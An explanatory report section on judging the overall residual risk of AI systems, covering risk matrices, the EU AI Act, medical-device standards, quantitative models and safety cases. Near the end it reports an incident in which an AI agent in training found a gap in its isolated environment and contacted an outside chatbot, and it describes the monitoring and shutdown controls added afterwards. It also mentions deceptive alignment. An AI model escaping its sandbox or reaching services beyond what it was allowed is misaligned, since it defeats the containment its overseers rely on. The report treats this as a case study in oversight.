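The councillors have to vote on the whole chatbot, so they need to know its overall residual risk, meaning the combined risk from all its remaining harms. Even a matrix that ranks every risk correctly rates them one at a time. It can give the councillors good grounds for refusing to launch, since one intolerable harm may be enough. But it can't show that the total risk is acceptable, because the total depends on how the harms are connected, which the matrix doesn't record.

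### Twenty-four green cells

Suppose the council's final register lists 24 harms, each with a 5% chance of happening within a year and a cost of £100,000. On the council's grid, each harm has a likelihood of 2 and a severity of 3, so it scores 6 and is green. The council accepts green risks without further action, so it would launch.

The chance that at least one of the harms happens lies between two limits:

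largest single probability ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the probabilities

The sum is 24 × 5% = 120%, and no probability can exceed 100%, so the answer could be anything from 5% to 100%. It is 5% if the harms always happen together. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. It reaches 100% if the harms coincide as little as possible. (Twenty harms at 5% that never coincide already use up the whole 100%, so the other four have to overlap with them.)

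The table shows how the council's own grid would rate the 24 harms if the team entered them as one risk.

| How the harms are connected | Chance of at least one | Average loss if any happen | Score as a single risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| They always happen together | 5% | £2.4 million | 2 × 5 = 10, yellow |
| They are independent | 71% | About £170,000 | 4 × 3 = 12, yellow |
| They overlap as little as possible | 100% | £120,000 | 5 × 3 = 15, red |

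None of the three cases is green. The expected loss is £120,000 a year in each, because expected losses add up however the harms are connected. The council's data leak was rated yellow with an expected loss of only £50,000.

The harms of a real AI system are probably partly dependent, because they share causes. Suppose there is a 4% chance of a bad model update that would trigger all 24 harms, and that without it each harm has about a 1% chance of happening independently. Each harm still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 25%, down from 71% if they were all independent. Meanwhile, the chance of losing the full £2.4 million rises from practically nothing to 4%. A council that could absorb one or two losses of £100,000, but not 24 at once, would be worse off than if the harms were independent.

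The separate averages in the Delphi study, which also covered 24 risks, can't supply a total for the same reason.

Even a team that knew exactly how its harms were connected couldn't work out the total risk from the grid, because each level covers too wide a range. For example, 24 independent harms in the "under 5%" row would look the same on the grid whether each had a probability of 0.1% or 4.9%, but the chance of at least one occurring would be about 2% in the first case and 70% in the second.

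### Splitting and omission

Splitting a risk into several rows makes a matrix greener, as with the five routes to the council's leak, and can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a larger council puts the chance of a £2 million leak from its own chatbot at 25%. With a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 5, the risk scores 15. That score is red, so the council can't launch the chatbot.

An officer then replaces this row with six, one for each way the leak could happen. If the six ways are independent and equally likely, each has a chance of about 4.7%. Each new row therefore has a likelihood rating of 1 and a score of 5, so six green cells replace the red one.

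The officer may have had an innocent reason, since each route needs its own fix and probably its own engineer. The council could keep the six rows for the engineers, add a parent row that rates the leak as a whole, and apply its acceptance limit to that row.

Omitted harms are harder to guard against. A harm that nobody lists has no cell, so a register with a serious gap looks safer than a complete one. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and their frameworks concentrated on predefined categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's 2023 scorecard had a row for "unknown unknowns", although nobody can test a model for a danger they haven't thought of.

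A team can at least record how it searched for harms. If the last workshop added five new ones, the list probably isn't finished. The councillors have some reason to trust the list if three more workshops with different people added none.

### Rules for combining the ratings

Organisations use several rules to turn a risk register into a single verdict on overall risk. A sound rule should give the same verdict whether the officer lists the leak as one risk or splits it into several, but the usual rules don't.

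| Rule | Leak as one row | Leak as six rows |
|---|---|---|
| No red cells | Fails | Passes |
| Highest score | 15 | 5 |
| Average score | 15 | 5 |
| Sum of scores | 15 | 30 |

The rule against red cells is attractive because anyone can check it. OpenAI's 2023 scheme had a similar rule for deployment. Such a rule relies on the limit for each risk being strict enough that the total risk is tolerable, however many risks pass.

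An organisation can make that assumption true by first setting a limit on the total risk, then dividing it among the harms. This works because the chance of at least one harm cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. If the council would tolerate a 20% chance of at least one £100,000 loss, it could limit each of its 24 harms to 0.83%, and the total would stay within 20% however the harms were connected. Aviation regulators used a similar method when they divided a total of one catastrophe in ten million flight-hours among an assumed hundred failure conditions, which allowed each a chance of one in a billion per flight-hour. The council couldn't enforce a 0.83% limit with its grid, because the bottom row covers chances up to 5%.

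Using the highest score assumes that the worst risk is much larger than the rest combined, which is sometimes true. If one risk had an expected loss of £5 million, the 24 green harms would add only 2% to it. But when the risks are all of similar size, 24 of them get the same score as one. This matters little in the Australian assessment, where the highest rating only triggers closer scrutiny.

Averaging is the worst of these rules, because a team can improve its result by listing trivial harms. After the workshop, the council's two risks scored 16 and 12, an average of 14, which is red. If the team added four risks such as typing errors, each scoring 1, the average would drop to 5.3, which is green.

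A sum of the rows' scores at least goes up when a team finds another harm, but it treats ordinal scores as amounts. Thirty rows that each score 1 add up to 30, more than a single row with the maximum score of 25. Yet the thirty rows together have an expected loss of under £15,000, while the single row has one of over £800,000.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that some researchers propose a weighted sum, with extra weight for the most relevant hazards. Weights can express priorities, but the scores are still ranks, not amounts. Adding up expected losses instead of scores would solve that problem and largely solve the splitting problem. However, the total would be the same for one loss of £2.4 million and 24 separate losses of £100,000, and money, injuries and rights would need a common unit.

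The remaining option is for experts to judge the system as a whole. They can notice that six risks rated green all depend on the same tired officer, which calculations on the scores would not reveal. But they have to know about such connections and agree on how they affect the overall risk. Raters often disagree even about single harms, and a group that has spent months on a project may judge the overall risk acceptable because it wants to launch. Expert judgement is more credible when someone writes down the method and criteria before the experts see the results.

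### What the EU's AI Act requires

The most important legal rule on this question is in the EU's AI Act, although the Act doesn't apply to a British council's chatbot. *Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to reduce risk until "the relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk are both "judged to be acceptable". A register with no red cells could support the first judgement, but it can't replace the second, because the Act requires both.

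Both judgements must be favourable, so a high-risk system fails if even one risk is unacceptable, no matter how low its other risks are rated.

Article 9 sets no numerical level of acceptable risk and doesn't specify who judges whether risk is acceptable, so in practice the provider does. Providers must consider risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but only those they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. Even a fully compliant provider might therefore judge the overall risk acceptable without counting the risks it can't reasonably reduce.

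Legislators weakened the rule before it became law. The European Commission's proposal required "any" residual risk to be acceptable, and the final text changed "any" to "relevant". The proposal also required providers to reduce risks as far as possible, but they now have to do so only as far as is technically feasible. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, written during the negotiations, called the Commission's approach unworkable. It argued for considering reasonableness, costs and benefits, with more involvement from stakeholders and more guidance from regulators. The final Article 9 requires overall risk to be judged acceptable but still doesn't mention benefits as part of that judgement.

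None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the supporting standards were late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

### The medical device standard

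Medical device makers have for years distinguished a device's overall risk from its individual risks. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, requires manufacturers to evaluate the overall residual risk of every device, even if each individual risk is acceptable. By contrast, the standard's benefit-risk analysis for individual risks covers only the unacceptable ones (Outsourced Pharma, 2021).

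BSI's *Overall residual risk and the new ISO 14971* explains what the third edition of the standard, published in 2019, requires. The manufacturer must consider every individual residual risk and weigh the total against the benefits of the device's intended use. It must also set out its method and criteria in the risk management plan. The method can include data on similar devices already on sale and the judgement of a team from several disciplines who know the device.

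The limit for the total risk can differ from the limit for each risk. Outsourced Pharma (2020) notes that the guidance accompanying the standard allows this, as long as the manufacturer identifies both limits in its plan. The council could accept an expected loss of up to £10,000 from any one harm and £50,000 from all of them together. Each of the 24 green harms would then pass, at £5,000, but the chatbot as a whole would fail, at £120,000.

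The approach only partly carries over to AI. A company with a new insulin pump can look up how often older pumps have hurt people, and the patient who benefits from the pump also bears most of the risk. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses and a short accident record, and many of the people it could harm will never use it.

### The unfinished European standard

European standards bodies are writing an AI counterpart to ISO 14971, called prEN 18228. The May 2026 draft, listed in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, has separate clauses on criteria for residual risk and for overall residual risk, and a further chapter on evaluating overall residual risk. It requires providers to set objective criteria but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so two providers could both follow the standard and accept very different levels of overall risk.

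The draft also counts interference with a fundamental right as a harm, even if the person suffers no loss and never finds out. Some rights are absolute, which the draft defines as rights that nobody may limit under any circumstances. A provider could hardly defend interference with an absolute right by citing a low severity score, but no provider can reduce the probability of such interference to zero. An annex covers how to set acceptability criteria for rights.

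The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management. The German public could comment on the risk management draft until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the standard's publication date.

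The standard's content will matter because regulators will presume that a system complies with the Act's requirements if it conforms to the harmonised standards covering them. The public may have limited influence on that content. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explained that an AI standard could skip its formal vote if the consultation went well, in which case the two bodies would deal with any comments in the next version. If they treat prEN 18228 this way, objections to its rules on overall risk would not change the first version before it goes into use. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026) called for more openness in this work.

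### The Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models face separate rules in the safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies sign voluntarily. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) chaired the groups that wrote the chapter. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories agree to specify criteria for accepting systemic risks, determine whether their model's systemic risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to go ahead.

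Ziosi and colleagues point out that the Code allows a risk matrix as one way to express an estimate. The Code's examples include a cell described in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", and one with ranges for probability and for damage in euros. The second kind is far more useful for calculating total risk.

Signatories also have to leave a safety margin, which should cover changes in the risk after the assessment, weaknesses in the assessment, and safeguards that fail or that users get around. Margins are especially important for overall risk, because an over-optimistic team tends to make the same mistake in every row. If each of the council's 24 harms had a probability of 8% instead of 5%, the chance of at least one would rise from 71% to 86%, assuming independence. No cell would change colour, because 5% and 8% are in the same level.

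The European Commission presents the Code as a tool for complying with the Act, comparable to a harmonised standard, but only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested one for general-purpose models.

### How large the risk is, and who may accept it

Whether the chance of at least one harm is 71% is a factual question that better data would help answer, even if nobody can answer it precisely. Two councillors who agree on every estimate can still disagree about whether 71% is acceptable, because that depends on their values. A green cell combines an estimate of the risk with a judgement that it is acceptable, so a reader who disagrees with the rating can't tell which one to challenge.

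The value question is partly about who gains and who loses. Suppose the chatbot saves the council £200,000 a year in staff time, and the £120,000 of expected losses falls entirely on residents. A simple cost-benefit analysis would show a net gain of £80,000, which supports launching the chatbot. But the residents who lose their rent money would get none of that gain unless the council set up a compensation fund.

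Some established techniques settle such questions implicitly. Ziosi and colleagues describe "risk bearing capacity", the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A council with a large budget can easily bear a loss of £120,000, but a tenant two months behind with the rent can't bear a loss of £1,000. Another principle, "globally at least equivalent", lets an organisation accept a higher risk in one place if it has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The council might accept more leaks in exchange for fewer wrong answers, but a stranger's correct benefit payment doesn't compensate the woman whose address reaches a violent former partner.

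The choice of baseline has similar effects. AI developers increasingly measure marginal risk, the extra risk compared with some alternative, such as their own last model or a competitor's. This is reasonable for a single decision, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. Over many decisions, however, small increases can compound into a large one. If each new model is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth release after the first can be about 2.6 times as risky as the first, even though every release passed the test.

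Mantelero sees a trade-off of this kind in the AI Act itself. By choosing "acceptable" risk as its standard, the EU accepted some side effects for individuals and society in return for the future benefits of investment in AI. Legislators have more authority to make such a trade-off than a provider colouring the cells of its own matrix, so providers have good reason to involve the people who bear the risk. The draft European standard mentions that consultation is useful for setting acceptability criteria, and Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for public input and panels of different stakeholders.

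### As low as reasonably practicable

Older safety-critical industries often divide risk into three regions. Risk in the top region is intolerable, meaning no ordinary benefit can justify it. Risk in the bottom region is low enough to accept without further treatment. An organisation may run a risk in the middle region only if it has reduced it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British practice, this means taking every available measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

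Ziosi and colleagues report that, for UK nuclear power, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. A plant with 200 independent types of accident, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone in a year, would have a total risk of about one in 5,000. That is twice the limit, even though each type of accident, rated separately, would be on the border of broadly acceptable.

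Red, yellow and green bands resemble these regions, but a cell's rating depends only on the size of the risk. In the middle region, tolerability also depends on what else the council could do and how much that would cost. Closing the old test account cost almost nothing, so ALARP would have required it whatever the leak's score. A yellow rating would not justify leaving the account open, but a risk with the same rating might be tolerable if the council had already taken every affordable measure.

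A team that reviews risks row by row can also miss measures that are worth taking for the system as a whole. Suppose a monitoring service costs £30,000 a year and would halve the chance of each of the chatbot's 24 harms. It would save £2,500 a year on any single row, so a team looking at each row separately would reject it. Across all 24 rows it would save £60,000 a year, so the council should buy it.

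Applying ALARP to frontier AI is harder, because developers often can't say how much risk a safeguard removes. ALARP could also become an excuse for doing little, since a company under competitive pressure may conclude that few measures are practicable. The upper limit on risk is meant to prevent this, and someone has to set it before anyone argues about costs.

### The missing criteria for frontier AI

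Frontier developers mostly lack a limit on overall risk. In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found that companies tend to decide on risks one at a time, and that criteria for accepting the total are often absent or implicit. The companies' capability thresholds don't help them judge total risk, because there is no way to compare two models that have each crossed one threshold with one model that has crossed two.

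The harms are also very different in kind, and include money stolen in cyberattacks, deaths from weapons, the erosion of public trust, and discrimination. Ziosi and colleagues list the criteria for accepting aggregate risk as an open problem, and note that little research has examined whether older methods of aggregation work for frontier AI. A partial solution is to add up only harms of the same kind. A developer could estimate one total for deaths and another for financial losses, each with its own limit, and judge interference with rights separately. The developer would have several totals instead of one, but would not have to put a monetary value on a death.

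Ziosi and colleagues also ask whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. For severe harms, it probably should. No reduction in billing errors makes up for a substantial chance that a model helps someone start a pandemic, and a rule that allowed such trade-offs would encourage developers to look for offsetting improvements. The case is weaker for moderate harms, where a large improvement in one area may justify a small excess of risk in another.

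Developers could write down a risk tolerance now, even a rough one. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives two reasons. A company without an explicit tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it. Publishing a figure also lets outsiders see when the company later relaxes its standards.

### What a matrix can contribute

A defender of matrices can accept these criticisms and still use one, because Article 9 calls for a judgement rather than a calculation, and no other method can show that a risk is acceptable from data alone. Even if a perfect probability model put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% a year, somebody would still have to decide whether that was too high. Quantified models and safety cases can supply some of what a matrix lacks, but they also need criteria for what is acceptable.

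The grid helps a team judge overall risk by documenting that they considered each listed harm separately, which the law will require for high-risk systems anyway. A red cell can stop a launch before anyone assesses the total risk. The register also lets people who weren't in the workshop object to specific problems, such as a missing harm or a doubtful rating.

This defence works only if the organisation judges the overall risk separately. A director who sees a page of green cells may assume that somebody has already done so. The council could prevent this by printing a warning under the grid that each colour applies to a single risk. It could also give councillors a second page with the total expected loss, divided between the council and residents, and a range for the chance of at least one serious harm. On the same page, it could list the causes and safeguards that several rows share,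 and the affordable measures it has decided not to take.

The councillors would then vote on the total. Their minutes should record the level they accepted, who bears the risk and what those people get in return, so next year's councillors can check whether any of this has changed.

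## What can supplement or replace a matrix?

An organisation that needs more than a matrix has four main options. They address different weaknesses of matrices, and all of them take more work than filling one in.

| Method | What it adds | Fault it repairs | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic risk assessment | A systematic search for harms and the steps leading to each | Missing harms, vague entries | Time from several kinds of specialist |
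| Quantitative risk model | Probabilities and losses with ranges | Wrong rankings, no usable total | Estimates for every step and for how the steps are connected |
| Displays of uncertainty | The spread of possible losses and the quality of the evidence | Very different risks that look alike | More for readers to learn |
| Safety case | A written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough | Ratings with no visible reasoning | Writing, reviewing and updating the argument |

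### Probabilistic risk assessment

Probabilistic risk assessment traces the sequences of events that could end in harm and estimates how likely each is. It became prominent during the Apollo space programme. Nuclear engineers use it to estimate the chance of damage to a reactor's core and to decide where safeguards would help most. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns the method into a spreadsheet workbook for general-purpose AI.

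A neural network has no parts with known failure rates that assessors could combine, as a power engineer can with generators and breakers, so Wisakanto and colleagues begin with the system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and whom it could affect. Assessors take one of these at a time, imagine it at the highest level plausible for the system, hold everything else fixed and look for new harms. They consider harms from the system succeeding at something undesirable as well as harms from failure.

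The council's list would have benefited from this. Wrong answers are a failure, but nobody at the workshop mentioned that a chatbot that explains the benefit rules very well could also help a fraudster make a false claim.

The assessors then write a step-by-step scenario for each harm and give it a severity level and a likelihood level. The six severity levels start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths, with equivalents for other kinds of harm. The thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers and rounding (21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270), so each level is wider than the one below. Likelihood levels mostly cover a factor of ten each, from 10–100% at the top to between one in 100 million and one in 10 million at the bottom.

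These scales separate rare catastrophes far better than the UK toolkit's "under 5%" row. However, the lowest likelihood level covers only chances below one in a trillion, and a one-in-a-billion risk falls in a gap above it. The scales also wouldn't suit the council, because the lowest severity level starts at one death or $10 million, and a £500,000 leak falls below that.

The workbook has three outputs. A report card lists the highest risk level for each group of characteristics and for the system as a whole. A log records the scenarios and the reasoning behind them. A tallied risk matrix shows the number of scenarios in each cell. The counts in the excerpt below are invented, but the risk levels in brackets are the workbook's own.

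| Likelihood | 700+ deaths | 40,000+ deaths | 3.5 million+ deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 2 (level 5) | 1 (level 6) | 0 (level 7) |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 5 (level 4) | 3 (level 5) | 1 (level 6) |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 4 (level 3) | 6 (level 4) | 2 (level 6) |

The highest level here, 6, doesn't show how many scenarios reached it. The tally shows that four did. But counts also rise when assessors search harder or split one scenario into several, so a fuller grid may mean a more thorough assessment rather than a more dangerous system.

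The risk levels still come from a lookup table, so a smaller expected harm can rank above a larger one, as in other matrices. An 11% chance of 800 deaths (88 expected deaths) gets level 7, while a 0.09% chance of 400 million deaths (360,000 expected deaths) gets level 6. Wisakanto and colleagues' method improves how assessors find and describe harms, but it still ranks those harms as a matrix does.

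A full assessment is demanding because it needs experts in several fields and access to details that developers of closed models often keep private. Wisakanto and colleagues offer eleven versions, from a quick pass over broad groups of characteristics to a detailed study of how they interact, but acknowledge that an organisation short of time may find the deeper ones too demanding. The workbook was still an early version in its first user tests when they published, so it was too soon to know whether two teams would reach similar levels.

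### Quantitative risk models

A quantitative risk model keeps the numbers instead of converting them to levels. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as two tasks done together: mapping the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. The paper criticises most work on AI for doing only one. For instance, developers publish scores for what their AI models can do, but these scores are only an input to a risk model, since they don't measure how many criminals would use the AI or whom they would attack.

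Wisakanto and colleagues give a simple chain for misuse:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Each probability after the first assumes that the previous step has happened. The council could break its data leak into a similar chain of steps, using invented estimates for the chatbot after the old test account is closed.

| Step within a year | Best estimate | Range |
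|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to extract other residents' data | 50% | 33–75% |
| They get past the safeguards, if they try | 40% | 27–60% |
| They take thousands of claims before staff stop them, if they get past | 50% | 33–75% |

The best estimates multiply to 10%, which was the security team's original guess. The three low figures multiply to 3% and the three high ones to 34%, but the three estimates are unlikely to all be too low or all be too high.

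A Monte Carlo simulation accounts for this by drawing a value for each step from its range, multiplying the three values and repeating the process thousands of times. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, and errors in the estimates are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then about nine in ten of the results fall between 5% and 20%.

The last assumption is often wrong. If the security team underrates attackers in general, all three estimates will be too low. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the range is again 3% to 34%, which spans three levels of the UK scale. Touzet and colleagues criticise published work on quantifying AI risk for tending to overlook such connections.

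A chain is more useful than a single guess of 10% because it shows where a safeguard would act. If the council limited how many claims one session can open, the last step might fall from 50% to 10%, and the chance of a large leak from 10% to 2%. Different people can also estimate different steps, and tests can inform some of the estimates. In one of Wisakanto and colleagues' examples, testers get past a safety filter 30% of the time, and assessors treat this as partial evidence for one step. They shouldn't use 30% as the estimate for that step, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one of five would succeed is 83%.

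Splitting a risk into a chain of steps can bias the estimate downwards. Each extra step multiplies the estimate by a probability below one, so ten steps at 80% each give 11%. A team that describes one route to disaster in great detail and forgets the others will get a number that is too low.

Modellers use Bayesian networks for harms that share causes. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events it affects, with a probability for every combination. The bad software update that could trigger all 24 of the council's harms would be one point with 24 arrows. Modellers could then use the network to calculate the total, which the grid does not provide.

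*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach to cybercrime. It starts with the baseline risk without AI and breaks attacks into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. It then links the estimates to indicators such as scores on Cybench and BountyBench, which test hacking skills. Finally, it samples from a Bayesian network to find how much AI raises the expected harm.

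Several increases that each look modest can together more than double the expected harm. Suppose 100 criminals each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim £20,000. The expected annual loss is £1 million. If AI raises the number of criminals to 120, the attempts per criminal to 15 and the success rate to 6%, the expected loss rises to £2.16 million.

A ratio like this can be more reliable than the totals behind it. If the £20,000 figure is wrong by a factor of ten in both cases, the ratio is still 2.16. But a ratio can't show whether the risk is acceptable, because doubling a trivial loss hardly matters.

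People have to supply most of these numbers. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration, which means checking how well experts' stated probabilities match what happens. The check is needed because credentials are a poor guide. The airline's researchers, for example, felt able to rely on only four of 14 experienced pilots. The cybercrime model also uses language models as estimators and compares their results with people's. That makes the estimates easier to update, but the two could agree and both be wrong.

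Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic guarantees, which are requirements that must hold however unlikely the failure is. The council can guarantee that its chatbot won't reveal claims, whatever anyone types, by giving it no access to them. Developers of advanced AI can rarely make such guarantees about a model's behaviour, because they don't design its internal workings by hand. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into provably safe AI.

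### Displays that show uncertainty

A team can improve its display without building a full model. The simplest change is to draw the leak as a bar from 5% to 20%, with a tick at 10%, instead of a dot in a cell. A full probability distribution also shows how likely each value in the range is.

An exceedance curve is the most useful picture of total losses, because it shows the chance of losing at least any given amount. The table below gives points from two such curves for the council's 24 green harms. One curve treats the harms as independent, and the other includes the 4% chance of a bad update that triggers them all.

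| Loss of at least | Independent harms | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 71% | 25% |
| £200,000 | 34% | 6% |
| £300,000 | 12% | 4% |
| £500,000 | 0.6% | 4% |
| £1 million | Under 0.001% | 4% |

The expected loss and the 24 green cells are the same in both cases, but the curves are very different. A council with modest reserves could set a limit on the curve, such as no more than a 1% chance of losing £1 million. Harms that occur independently would meet this limit, but harms with a shared cause would exceed it.

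Curves still don't show whether the numbers are based on good evidence. The risk researcher Terje Aven argues that a probability should come with a judgement about the strength of the knowledge behind it. Aven and Roger Flage consider knowledge strong if the assumptions are reasonable, there is plenty of reliable data, experts broadly agree and people understand how the harm comes about. Floris Goerlandt and Genserik Reniers have proposed adding such judgements to risk diagrams, so that readers see the strength of the evidence next to the rating.

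The council could use solid dots for well-supported ratings and hollow dots for guesses. The risk of wrong answers might get a half-filled dot, since the team has results from 400 trial questions but doesn't know how residents act on what they read. The leak would get a hollow dot. The dots are most useful on green risks, because they help the council tell which ones it can reasonably set aside and which may be green only because nobody has looked into them.

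These marks are easy to add, but they are another ordinal scale, and a team can overrate its own evidence. Readers can also misread them, and Sutherland's flood experiments didn't test them.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Part of the council's safety case might look like this:

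| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can open a claim without logging in | An outside security test | A forgotten account, like the one the engineer found |
| Each login opens only that resident's claim | A code review and 1,000 automated tests | A new version of the chatbot |
| Staff would stop a leak within an hour | Two surprise drills | A leak at the weekend |

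This approach lets a councillor ask specific questions, such as whether anybody ran a drill on a Sunday, whereas a yellow cell lets them dispute only its colour.

Wisakanto and colleagues raise two objections to safety cases. Writers who want a convincing case may define the setting so narrowly that it leaves out awkward risks. The argument can also be brittle, since one false claim may make the whole argument fail. Brittleness is partly an advantage, because a matrix that depends on a false assumption usually stays green and hides the error. The narrow setting is the more serious problem. Touzet and colleagues make the related point that safety cases aren't meant to map every scenario or estimate every risk, so they should draw on risk models and not replace them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which brings methods from safety-critical industries to frontier AI, combines a safety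 case with a risk assessment in its worked example. The example covers a model's ability to help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

OpenAI has moved in this direction during 2026. In its September training guidelines, it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. According to 卜, in the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines also try to counter wishful thinking by having a colleague from outside the training team write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case. The team has to reply, and senior leaders then review the case. Any one of them can veto the training run. These checks are useful, but everyone with a veto works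 for OpenAI.

In November, OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that the review covers both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

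The same report describes an incident that shows why separate claims are useful. On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a gap in its isolated environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it.

On a matrix, the incident would have moved one risk up a row or two. Suppose instead that a safety case had claimed that the model couldn't reach the internet, that monitoring would detect it if it did, and that staff could stop it quickly. The incident would have refuted the first claim, supported the second and cast serious doubt on the third. Each result points to a different repair. OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers and a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds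 of an order.

### The dispute over false precision

The usual objection to quantified methods is that they make guesses look like measurements. The simulation of the council's leak can produce an average of 10.9%, although its only inputs were three guesses. Wisakanto and colleagues favour estimating probabilities, but they list reasons to distrust such estimates for rare AI events: people find it hard to tell one small probability from another, few experts are qualified, and there is almost no record to check forecasts against. People also drop caveats when they repeat numbers. A councillor who reads "10%, with a range of 5% to 20%" will probably tell colleagues "10%".

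A matrix contains the same guesses as a simulation. Although the "unlikely" row looks more modest, putting the leak there means assigning it a probability between 5% and 20%, the same range the simulation uses. Written probabilities are also easier to check than yellow cells, which can't be scored against the number of harms that occur. If the council rates 50 harms at 10% each, about five should happen within the year, and if 20 do, the team was far too optimistic.

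The reply doesn't justify giving estimates to a decimal place. Wisakanto and colleagues take a middle position, using likelihood levels that each span a factor of ten, with written reasons for each choice. This avoids implying that assessors can distinguish 10% from 12%, but a range does this better. A team that believes the probability is between 15% and 30% can report that range, while on the UK scale it has to choose between two rows, either of which would misstate its belief.

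Wisakanto and colleagues also argue that precision matters little for global catastrophes, since even a very small chance of one implies a large expected harm. That is a good reason to take such a risk seriously, but it doesn't help much with deciding what to spend. If experts' estimates run from one in a thousand to one in a million, the expected harm varies a thousandfold, and a developer can't use the model to decide whether a year's delay is worth it. Publishing the range is still better than publishing a colour, because it makes clear that the decision rests on something other than the estimate.

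For smaller risks, a team can check whether the uncertainty would change its decision. Suppose a safeguard would halve the chance of the council's £500,000 leak. It would save £12,500 a year if the original chance is 5% and £50,000 if it is 20%. The council should buy the safeguard at £5,000 a year and reject it at £80,000, whichever figure is right. A better estimate is worth paying for only if the price is between £12,500 and £50,000 a year.

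### When a matrix is enough

Most organisations don't need a Bayesian network for most of their risks. A matrix is enough when:

- the team uses it to start a discussion or to choose what to examine next, and examines every harm in the top severity column anyway;
- the worst plausible loss has a ceiling, and the anchors cover it;
- the harms have few causes in common, or somebody assesses the total separately;
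- any estimate within the plausible range would lead to the same action.

The retailer meets these conditions once it caps unapproved refunds at £1,000 a week. Fraudsters can then take at most £52,000 a year through them, the accounts will show the real rate within a month, and the retailer can switch the agent off. A simulation would cost more than it could save.

The council's grid is good enough for choosing which harms to investigate, but the council needs the total risk to vote on the launch. The leak is worth analysing as a chain of events, with ranges for the estimates, because the council may have to buy an expensive safeguard.

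A matrix is poorly suited to assessing a model that might help someone build a weapon, because the potential loss has no upper limit, many routes to harm depend on the same safeguards, and a copied model can't be recalled. The developer of such a model needs written scenarios, ranges for each step that experts can estimate, and a safety case that people outside the company have tried to find flaws in.
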